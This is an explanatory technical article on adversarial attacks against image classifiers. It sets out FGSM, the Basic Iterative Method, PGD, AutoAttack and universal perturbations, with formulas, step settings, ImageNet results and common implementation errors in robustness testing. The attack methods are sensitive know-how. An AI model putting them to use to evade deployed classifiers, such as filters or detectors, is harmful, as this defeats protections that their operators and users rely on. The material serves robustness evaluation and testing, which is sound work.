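# Universal adversarial perturbations, surrogate models and the Basic Iterative Method in black-box attacks on classifiers

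## Attack settings, perturbation limits and success measures

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen so that a machine-learning classifier outputs a different label. In the usual example, someone adds a faint pattern to a photograph's pixels, and the classifier's label changes although people still see the same object. Researchers and security testers compute such perturbations because random testing rarely finds the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

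A perturbation is easiest to compute with full access to the classifier, which testers often lack. For example, a company may offer its classifier only through an interface that takes an image and returns a label. The tester then works in the black-box setting, using only the classifier's responses. The tester can use these responses to search for one perturbation that works on many images, or to train a surrogate, a model that the tester has full access to and uses in place of the target.

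Surrogate attacks depend on perturbations carrying over from one model to another. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first observed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), between networks with different layers and even between networks with disjoint training sets. On handwritten digits, images computed against one small network produced error rates between 2.7% and 38.2% on five other models.

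### The classifier, its loss and the input gradient

A classifier takes a list of numbers and outputs one label from a fixed set. For a colour image, the numbers are the red, green and blue brightness at each pixel, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. A neural network usually computes a probability for every label and then outputs the most probable one.

The loss is a number that measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label. It is most commonly the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%. During training, the developers adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the training images. An attacker leaves the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

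An attacker uses the input gradient to decide which way to adjust each input value. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train the classifier, computes all 150,528 of these rates in one pass, but it requires the classifier's parameters.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an input can matter. The model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with the number of values, even though no single value moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all weights have equal size, random signs typically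 shift the total by ε·m·√n, which for 150,528 values is about 388 times smaller than ε·m·n.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear for the same method to work. Their Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) adds ε times the sign of the input gradient to the image in one step. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of the same kind.

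Later evidence fits the claim about dimension, though not necessarily the explanation for it. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on three image collections, each at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400, and found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as resolution rose. They leave open whether this is due to the geometry of high-dimensional data or the way people build networks.

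### What a limit of 8 allows

The literature mostly uses two measures of a perturbation's size. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The two norms can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. For example, a perturbation that moves each of 150,528 values up or down by 8 has a maximum norm of 8 and a Euclidean norm of about 3,104, while one that changes a single value by 200 is 200 in both norms.

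The perturbation limit, written ε, is the largest norm the perturbation may have. In the maximum norm, the limit applies to each colour value separately. Digital images commonly store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 allows each one to change by up to about 3% of the full range. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, but a value of 250 can rise only to 255.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) set limits of 10 in the maximum norm and 2,000 in the Euclidean norm. The average image in their validation set had norms of about 250 and 50,000, so each limit was about 4% of the corresponding average. The maximum-norm limit allows every value in an image to change by up to 10. At 224 by 224 pixels, the Euclidean limit allows an attacker to change every value by about 5, or to change only 61 values from 0 to 255.

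Perturbation limits (ε) can be compared only when their norms and pixel ranges are known. Many programs divide pixel values by 255 before passing them to the network, so *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) gives the usual limit of 10 as 10/255, or about 0.039. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits scaled from 0 to 1, which would be about 64 on the 0–255 scale. In their well-known example on photographs, ε is 0.007, which corresponds to one brightness step after the network's own conversion of pixels.

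A norm limit is rather artificial, since a real attacker could change pixels by more than 8 steps or rotate the picture instead. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a classifier that fails under such a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because robustness within the limit does not imply robustness outside it.

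### What the tester can see

The tester's access to the classifier determines whether they can compute the input gradient, can only estimate it, or must do without it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge into white-box, gray-box and black-box. The table is ordered from most access to least.

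| What the tester has | NIST term | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, parameters and training data | White-box | Compute the input gradient |
| Architecture and parameters only | Gray-box in the general definition, white-box in the chapter on evasion | Compute the input gradient |
| Queries that return probabilities | Black-box (score-based) | Estimate the gradient, or search by trial |
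| Queries that return only a label | Black-box (decision-based) | Search along the boundary between labels |
| No queries before the final attempt | Black-box | Transfer from another model |

The split in the second row reflects an inconsistency in the taxonomy. Its general definition of white-box access includes the training data, so an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the data counts as gray-box. Its chapter on white-box evasion requires only the architecture and parameters. This second definition is more useful for work on perturbations, because computing an input gradient requires no knowledge of the training data.

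Sources also differ on how to classify an attacker who has access to the target's training data distribution. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, use "non-adaptive black-box" for an attacker who cannot query the target but can draw on that distribution. NIST lists access to identically distributed data as a common gray-box assumption. A tester who trains a surrogate on the same public image collection as the target is therefore running a black-box attack under the first scheme and a gray-box one under the second.

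In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) treat the attacker's data as a separate question. They consider how far the data overlap with the target's (not at all, partly or completely) and whether there are enough of them to train a useful model. Among the 164 attacks they survey, those without queries most often assume complete overlap. They found little work on attackers with plenty of data that only partly overlap with the target's, which they consider perhaps the most realistic case. High transfer rates in the literature have usually been obtained with data that favour the attacker.

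Real interfaces often fall between the third and fourth rows, returning probabilities for only the few most likely labels. In an experiment by Suya and colleagues, attacks did not get steadily stronger as the interface returned more information. With up to 100,000 queries per attack and only the top label's probability visible, the attack they adapted for this setting beat the previous best one but mostly did worse than an existing attack that ignores probabilities. The table ranks settings by how much information the attacker gets, and the best published attack for a given setting may still be immature.

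A failed black-box attack is limited evidence that a classifier is robust. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse.

### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Which matters depends on the application. For example, a malware filter has two labels, and its owner may care a great deal about malicious programs that pass as harmless and hardly at all about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

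Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, though perhaps less so than one might expect. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that reaching a chosen label took only modest extra distortion, and less at higher resolutions. They had full access to their models, so the result may not hold for a tester who sees only a model's responses.

A perturbation can also be input-specific or universal. An input-specific perturbation is computed for a single image, so each new image requires a new computation. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one fixed pattern that changes the label of most images it is added to. Once computed, it can be applied to a new image with one addition and no access to the model. Universal attacks may be targeted or untargeted.

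### Three ways to count success

Papers define a successful attack in different ways. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) gives three definitions. Under "prediction change", the perturbed image must get a different label from the original image. Under "corrupted instance", it must get a label other than the original's correct one. Under "error region", it must get a label that is wrong for the perturbed image. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that this last definition is rarely measurable, because the correct labels of perturbed images are usually unknown. The three definitions agree if the classifier labelled the original image correctly and the perturbation is too small to change what the image shows, but they can differ on images that the classifier had already mislabelled.

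Common measures of success differ in which images they count. The fooling rate, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report for universal perturbations, is the share of all images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The attack success rate is usually the share of correctly classified images that the perturbation causes the classifier to mislabel. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines it that way for untargeted attacks. Accuracy loss is the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy on perturbed ones, in percentage points.

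Take an invented test with 100 images, of which the classifier gets 80 right before the tester adds a perturbation to all of them.

| Before | After | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 44 |
| Right | Wrong | 36 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Wrong | A different wrong label | 10 |
| Wrong | The same wrong label | 6 |

The perturbation changes the label on 50 of the 100 images, so the fooling rate is 50%. Of these, 36 go from right to wrong, 4 from wrong to right, and 10 from one wrong label to another. Since 80 images were initially right, the success rate among initially correct inputs is 36/80, or 45%. Accuracy falls from 80% to 48%, a loss of 32 points. These three measures describe the same perturbation on the same classifier, but a reader who saw them in separate papers could easily take them for results of different strength.

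If the perturbation came from a surrogate, the transfer rate (the share of perturbed inputs that the target misclassifies) would be 52%, but the target already misclassified 16 of those 52 images before the attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define adversarial accuracy by attacking only the initially correct images and counting every other image as an error. This gives 44% here instead of 48%, because the four misclassified images that the perturbation happened to correct still count as errors.

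Converting between the fooling rate and the accuracy loss requires more than either figure alone. The fooling rate exceeds the accuracy loss by the share of images whose predictions changed from one wrong label to another, plus twice the share whose predictions changed from wrong to right, here 10 + 8 = 18 points. With a clean accuracy of 80% and a fooling rate of 50%, the accuracy loss could be anywhere from 10 to 50 points. Clean accuracy and fooling rate determine the loss exactly only when the classifier makes no errors on clean images. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes the same condition for converting between attack success and robust accuracy.

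Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Checking every perturbation is generally intractable, so testers run an attack to obtain an upper bound on robust accuracy, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains. A stronger attack would lower this bound. A low attack success rate may mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack searched poorly, and the second is always possible in a black-box test.

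### The order of work

In a black-box test, the tester sends images to the target, records its responses and counts the queries. The tester can use the responses directly to improve a universal perturbation, or train a surrogate on them and compute perturbations on the surrogate, typically with BIM. A tester who has a suitable public model can use it as the surrogate and skip collecting responses. In either case, the tester has to try the perturbations on the real target, with images that were not used to make them. If the owner will release the target's parameters, the tester also generates perturbations with full access and compares the two sets of results. Both tests use the same images, norm, perturbation limit and success measure, because differences in these could account for part of the gap between black-box and white-box results.

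## Generating a perturbation with the Basic Iterative Method

FGSM and BIM both use a model's input gradient to compute a perturbation, and the procedure is the same whether the model is the target or a surrogate. BIM requires more computation but usually reaches a higher loss within the same perturbation limit.

### FGSM and the linearised loss

Let J(X, y) be the loss for an image X with correct label y, and let g₁, …, gₙ be the entries of the input gradient, one for each colour value. For a small perturbation η, the loss is approximately

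J(X + η, y) ≈ J(X, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

Under a maximum-norm limit, each ηᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. This gives FGSM:

η = ε · sign(g).

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. A pixel with hardly any influence on the loss changes by as much as the most influential one, because the limit ε applies to each pixel separately.

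FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a two-label classifier that converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. For a given label, the gradient of the loss has the same signs at every input, so no perturbation within the limit raises the loss more than FGSM's. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

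In a deep network, the signs can change between the original image and the perturbed one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined this for piecewise linear networks, which divide the space of images into regions and are linear within each one. The line from an image to its FGSM counterpart crossed many regions, typically more than a line in a random direction. These networks are therefore not exactly linear over that distance, but they could still be approximately linear, since neighbouring regions may have similar gradients.

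### The update and the clipping rule

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced BIM as FGSM repeated with a small step size α:

X₀ = X

Xₖ₊₁ = Clip( Xₖ + α · sign(∇J(Xₖ, y)) )

Here Xₖ is the image after k steps and ∇J(Xₖ, y) is the input gradient at that image. The Basic Iterative Method recomputes this gradient at every step, while FGSM takes a single step using the gradient at the original image.

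The clipping rule acts on each colour value separately. If x is the original value and v is the value after a step, then

Clip(v) = min( 255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, v) ).

The inner maximum keeps the value from falling below 0 or x − ε, and the outer minimum keeps it from rising above 255 or x + ε. With x = 5 and ε = 16, for example, the value must stay between 0 and 21. The program measures x − ε and x + ε from the original image. If it measured them from the previous step instead, the changes could add up over many steps and take the image far outside the limit.

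Each BIM step uses one forward and one backward pass through the network, so 20 steps take about 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

### Loss, step size and stopping rule

Kurakin and colleagues used the common negative-logarithm loss. Increasing this loss makes the correct label less likely but doesn't favour any particular wrong label. This can produce uninteresting mistakes on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, many of them dog breeds. For example, an attack counts as a success if it makes the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

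Their least-likely-class method aims for a more serious mistake, such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane. It takes the label to which the model gives the lowest probability on the original image, here y_LL, and keeps it as the goal throughout:

Xₖ₊₁ = Clip( Xₖ − α · sign(∇J(Xₖ, y_LL)) )

The sign before α is now negative because a lower loss on y_LL means a higher probability for that label. Replacing y_LL with any other wrong label gives a targeted version of BIM.

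They chose a step size of α = 1 on the 0–255 scale. If the original pixels and ε are whole numbers, every intermediate image also has whole-number pixels and can be saved as an ordinary image file without loss. They set the number of steps to min(ε + 4, 1.25ε), which gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They describe this as a heuristic that lets the image reach the edge of the allowed range while keeping the computation manageable. At ε = 16, a colour value needs 16 steps in one direction to reach the edge, so 20 steps leave room for two steps in the wrong direction and two more to undo them.

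This version of BIM always runs for the full number of steps. Stopping as soon as the label changes would save computation and be enough for counting errors on the same model. But the resulting image may be only just across the boundary between two labels, so a slight change could restore the correct label. Further steps usually raise the loss but can also lower it, so the program should store the image with the highest loss so far.

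### A loss with two inputs

A small example shows how both methods can go wrong. Take the loss

J = x₁ + x₂ − 3x₁x₂,

start at (0, 0), and let each coordinate change by at most ε = 1. The gradient is (1 − 3x₂, 1 − 3x₁), which equals (1, 1) at the start, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 2 there. The actual loss is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, which is below the starting value of 0. FGSM has overshot, because the loss rises along the diagonal only as far as (1/3, 1/3) and falls after that.

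BIM with a step size of 0.25 does better, but then gets stuck:

| Step | Point | Gradient at that point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.3125 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.3125 |

From here the search alternates between the same two points forever. Smaller steps would hardly help, because both coordinates always receive the same change. The search therefore never leaves the diagonal, where the loss can't exceed 1/3. The highest loss in the allowed square is 3, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

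The same iteration can also start at (0.5, −0.2), where the gradient is (1.6, −0.5). The two coordinates then move in opposite directions, and after four steps the search reaches (1, −1), where J = 3. If the tester draws the starting point uniformly from the square and allows enough steps, the chance of reaching a loss of 3 is about 88%, and the chance that two independent starts both fail is only about 1.4%. Small steps reduce overshooting, but if the starting point is bad, the tester needs to try another one.

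### Projected Gradient Descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same iteration under the name Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) and started it at a random point within the perturbation limit. Projection replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For the maximum norm, the allowed set is a box, and clipping each coordinate gives the nearest point. Projection and clipping are therefore the same operation in the maximum norm, although *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists projection "instead of clipping" as a difference between PGD and BIM.

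The random start is therefore the only real difference between BIM and PGD in this setting, and not every version of PGD uses one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines PGD so that it may begin either at the original image or at a random point near it, so readers have to check which starting point a paper uses. Carlini and colleagues advise against reporting BIM and PGD as independent tests, and recommend running one of them alongside a different kind of attack.

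The algorithms differ under a Euclidean limit. Projection then shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε, and each step usually uses the gradient scaled to a fixed length instead of the gradient's signs.

The starting point seems to matter less on real networks than on the toy loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Extra starts can still find a few more errors. On a handwritten-digit network trained to resist PGD, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 90.4% when the attacker took the best of 20 such runs. One run of 100 steps left accuracy at 91.8% with an eighth of the computation of the 20 runs. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) recommends random restarts especially for models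 trained for robustness, because restarts let the attack explore more of the input space.

A random start can also increase the number of steps the attack needs. A colour value has to change by at most ε to reach either end of its allowed range from the original image, but may have to change by almost 2ε from a random point. The table compares the setting used by Kurakin and colleagues with three used by Mądry and colleagues and one from *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), which scaled the step size with ε.

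| Test | ε | Step size | Steps | Greatest total travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, BIM (2016) | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25ε |
| Handwritten digits, PGD | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Small photographs, PGD in training | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Small photographs, strongest PGD test | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5ε |
| Handwritten digits, scaled step size | 0.1 to 1.0 | ε/20 | 40 | 2ε |

In the second and third rows, some colour values can't cross from one end of their range to the other. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels, increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 lowered the accuracy of a PGD-trained network from 50.0% to 45.8%.

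### Inception v3 and the printed photographs

Kurakin and colleagues first compared their methods on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier to which they had full access, using all 50,000 validation images and limits ε from 2 to 128. FGSM roughly halved the accuracy even at ε = 2. Accuracy then changed little until about ε = 32, after which it slowly fell to almost zero at ε = 128, where people could no longer recognise the images either. BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM for ε below 48, and the least-likely-class method caused errors on most images even at fairly small ε.

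Above ε = 48, BIM stopped improving. At least at the top of the range, this must be a failure of the search, because with ε = 128 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier would then give them all one label and be right on only 0.1% of a validation set with 1,000 equally common labels.

They then tested whether the perturbations survive printing and photography. For each method and limit they picked 102 images at random, printed the clean and perturbed versions on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a phone. They held the camera by hand in normal indoor light, deliberately without careful control of angle or distance. A program located the printed images by the codes in the corners of each page, straightened and cropped them, and passed them to the classifier. These are the results at ε = 16, counting only the classifier's first choice of label:

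| Method | Clean, digital | Perturbed, digital | Clean, photo | Perturbed, photo | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The ranking of the methods reversed between digital images and photographs. The least-likely-class method went from by far the most damaging to the least damaging, while FGSM lost almost none of its effect.

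The destruction rate measures this loss directly. It counts only the images that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed, and gives the share that the classifier labels correctly again after they are photographed. Accuracy on the FGSM images barely changed despite a destruction rate of 12.5%, because photography also causes errors, which lowered accuracy by 5.5 points even on clean images.

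With 102 images per test, the difference between FGSM and BIM on digital images (36.3% and 28.4%) is within sampling error. The comparison on 50,000 images is much better evidence that BIM is stronger on digital images. The destruction rates are based on only about 50 images each, but 12.5% and 40.4% are far enough apart to be convincing, and the three methods ranked in the same order at every limit tested.

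Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference to iterative methods making subtler changes, which depend on exact pixel values and which a camera is likely to disturb. A second experiment is consistent with this explanation, though it did not isolate the cause. They chose images that the classifier mislabelled with at least 80% confidence after the perturbation, expecting these attacks to survive more often. The destruction rate fell from 12.5% to 5.1% for FGSM but rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for BIM, so high confidence on the digital image did not reliably indicate that a BIM perturbation would survive. A similar sensitivity to detail may also explain early findings that BIM perturbations transfer less well between models.

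Digital processing can also destroy adversarial perturbations. On 1,000 images at ε = 16, changes to brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of FGSM and BIM perturbations, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could destroy 80–90% of those from iterative methods. This matters when testing an online classifier that compresses uploaded images first.

In the photo test, the attacker had full knowledge of Inception v3. Kurakin and colleagues also showed a few of the printed images to a phone app that ran a different classifier, and some of them fooled it. They reported no success rate for this black-box demonstration.

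### How BIM fails

A classifier's accuracy can stay high after a BIM run for reasons unrelated to its robustness. Several of these reasons can be checked.

With too few steps, the loss is still rising when the attack ends. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose an automatic check that tracks the best loss and flags a run if its last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. They cite two defences whose developers tested them with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack's success rate stays the same. That test can miss a stuck search. On the toy loss, for example, a thousand more steps from (0, 0) would not raise the loss. Similarly, Croce and Hein found that 1,000-step PGD runs on real networks levelled off at a lower loss than their own method reached,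 whatever the fixed step size.

FGSM is the extreme case of too few steps. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images and found that it was 95.1% accurate on new FGSM images, 90.3% on clean images and 0.0% on images perturbed with seven steps of PGD. FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network had learned to handle only those. Carlini and colleagues point out that an iterative attack that does no better than FGSM is also suspicious, since it should find at least as many errors.

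A wrong pixel scale can make an attack look too weak or too strong. If the network expects pixels from 0 to 1 and a tester enters ε = 8 instead of 8/255, every pixel can take any value, and the attack succeeds on images that no person would recognise. The opposite mistake, applying 8/255 to pixels from 0 to 255, allows a change of about 0.03 of a brightness step, which disappears when the image is saved. The step size needs the same conversion. The simplest check is to save the perturbed image, reload it, and measure its largest difference from the original on the 0–255 scale. The difference should be close to ε and never above it.

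The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) prints the FGSM formula without the sign function, so anyone who implemented it as printed would get perturbations whose size depends on the gradient. The library makes clipping to the valid pixel range optional.

Another way to check the attack is to raise the limit, since its success rate should also rise and the classifier's accuracy should eventually drop to the level of guessing. Mądry and colleagues used this reasoning to dispute a published accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7 on pixels from 0 to 1. Any limit above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image uniform grey, so the attack used to measure that accuracy must have missed errors that were easy to produce.

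Vanishing gradients are harder to notice. A network computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the probability of the correct label is very close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss is very close to 0. The method uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient would do no harm in exact arithmetic. But computers round extremely small numbers to zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the pixel doesn't change. A large share of gradient entries that are exactly zero suggests this problem.

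Croce and Hein describe a published CIFAR-10 model that classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. An improved form of PGD with the usual loss lowered this only to 79.67%, but with a different loss the accuracy fell to 41.16%. They also showed that dividing the model's logits by a constant made PGD much more effective, although this changes none of the labels. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) classes vanishing gradients as a form of gradient masking, in which useful gradients are obscured but the model's errors remain.

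Gradients can also be unusable because the classifier contains a step with no derivative, such as rounding, which may produce an error message or a zero gradient. Pintor and colleagues recommend computing the gradient as if that step were a function that returns its input unchanged. Another possible cause is that the classifier adds randomness to each prediction, which may make the loss jump about under tiny changes to the image. In that case, they recommend averaging over many runs.

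In 2021, the PGD implementations in the four most widely used Python libraries returned the last image of the run, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier and the last one did not. *AttackBench*, a 2024 comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, also found faults that kept many of them from finding better perturbations or from running at all. Two tests described as "PGD, 20 steps" may therefore differ in strength.

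### What testers use now

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, has largely replaced BIM and plain PGD in white-box tests of robustness. It is a fixed set of four attacks that the tester doesn't have to tune. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail on it.

Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε. At set points in the run, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. Each update also keeps part of the previous update's direction.

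One Auto-PGD run uses the usual loss. The other aims at nine wrong labels in turn and uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid vanishing gradients. In its untargeted form, this loss is

−(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the logit of the correct label, z_other is the highest logit among the wrong labels, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes the numerator and the denominator equally, so the loss stays the same.

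In their comparison of 43 models, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. With the usual loss, their most consistently effective fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84%, against 54.00% for Auto-PGD. The new loss lowered these figures to 50.47% and 48.53%. An adaptive step size would not help in the toy example either, because from (0, 0) the search would still move only along the diagonal.

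The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that makes random changes and uses only the model's output scores. It provides a check on the other three. On one defence whose output jumps as the image changes, the two Auto-PGD attacks lowered accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, FAB did not lower it, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%.

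For 48 of 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

AutoAttack was still the usual choice in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public benchmark for robust classifiers, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also uses it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

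Attacks reported under this name don't always follow the full procedure, though. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and tested only a quarter of the images. The paper acknowledges that some borderline images will survive the weaker attack. Robust accuracies measured this way may be somewhat higher than those from the standard version.

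The full version of AutoAttack is not the strongest attack available either. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a later attack that handles the parts of the loss separately beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The later attack targets a kind of gradient masking in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient and steers the search in a poor direction.

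AutoAttack is also not well suited to work with surrogates. Pintor and colleagues found that it returned the original image whenever it failed to fool the model it was attacking. In a transfer test, the target would then receive an unperturbed image. BIM returns the perturbed image even if the surrogate's label has not changed, and that image may still fool the target.

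## Computing one perturbation for many inputs with full model access

BIM computes a perturbation for one image at a time. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) must also change the labels of images that were not used to compute it. The methods in this section all use the classifier's parameters, and most also need a set of sample images.

### The two conditions

Let k(x) be the label that the classifier outputs for an image x. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a perturbation v universal if it meets two conditions:

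1. ‖v‖ ≤ ε
2. P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition is the usual limit on the size of v. The second sets a minimum fooling rate over all the images the classifier might receive, where δ is the share of images that may keep their labels. With δ = 0.2, for example, v has to change at least 80% of the labels. A tester estimates this rate on new images, because v may work better on the images used to compute it.

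*Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) reports accuracy instead of the fooling rate because the fooling rate also counts cases where the perturbation corrects a mistake. The paper calls the fooling rate an uncommon metric, but papers on UAPs from 2025 still use it.

### Building the perturbation image by image

The algorithm from the 2016 paper starts with v = 0, a set of sample images and a target fooling rate. It then goes through the images one by one:

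1. Compare the classifier's labels for x + v and x. If they already differ, skip this image.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push r, in the Euclidean norm, for which x + v + r gets a different label from x.
3. Add r to v.
4. Project v back to the perturbation limit. In the maximum norm, this means clipping each of its values to between −ε and ε.
5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on the whole set. Stop if it exceeds the target, and otherwise make another pass.

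The second step uses DeepFool, an earlier attack that treats the nearby boundaries between labels as flat, moves the input to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. DeepFool needs gradients, so the algorithm requires full access to the model.

The algorithm usually needs several passes because a push that fools one image may restore the label of another, and the projection may remove part of a push. The table shows one pass on a linear classifier with two labels, one for positive scores and the other for negative scores. The six inputs have scores of +1, +2, +3, −1, −2 and −3. Because the classifier is linear, v shifts all six scores by the same amount. Each push is slightly larger than shown, so that the score crosses zero, and there is no perturbation limit yet.

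| Original score | Score with current v | Push | Total shift afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| −1 | −4 | +4 | +1 |
| −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |

After three inputs, the shift fools every positive input. Processing the fourth input undoes this, and at the end of the pass only the negative inputs have changed labels. The next pass has the same result, so with a target of 80% the algorithm would run forever. Shafahi and colleagues note that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, so a program should limit the number of passes.

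No other method could do better on this classifier, because the fooling rate can't exceed 50%, however large the perturbation. A shift of −2.5 flips only the inputs at +1 and +2. A shift beyond −3 flips all three positive inputs but none of the negative ones, and a positive shift can flip only the negative inputs.

### Results on ImageNet networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got much higher rates on real networks. They computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per label on average, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. The table gives the fooling rates on the validation set.

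| Network | Maximum norm 10 | Euclidean norm 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |

The rates on the 10,000 sample images were at most 2.4 points higher than these, so the perturbations had hardly overfitted. The networks' ranking by fooling rate depends on the norm. VGG-16 has the second-lowest rate in the maximum norm and the highest in the Euclidean norm, so results for one norm are poor evidence that one network is more robust than another.

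The algorithm can also work with far fewer images. With only 500, fewer than one per label, the perturbation for GoogLeNet fooled more than 30% of the validation set. This figure may depend on the implementation, though. Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, list only 16.61% for the same algorithm, network and number of images, and don't explain the difference.

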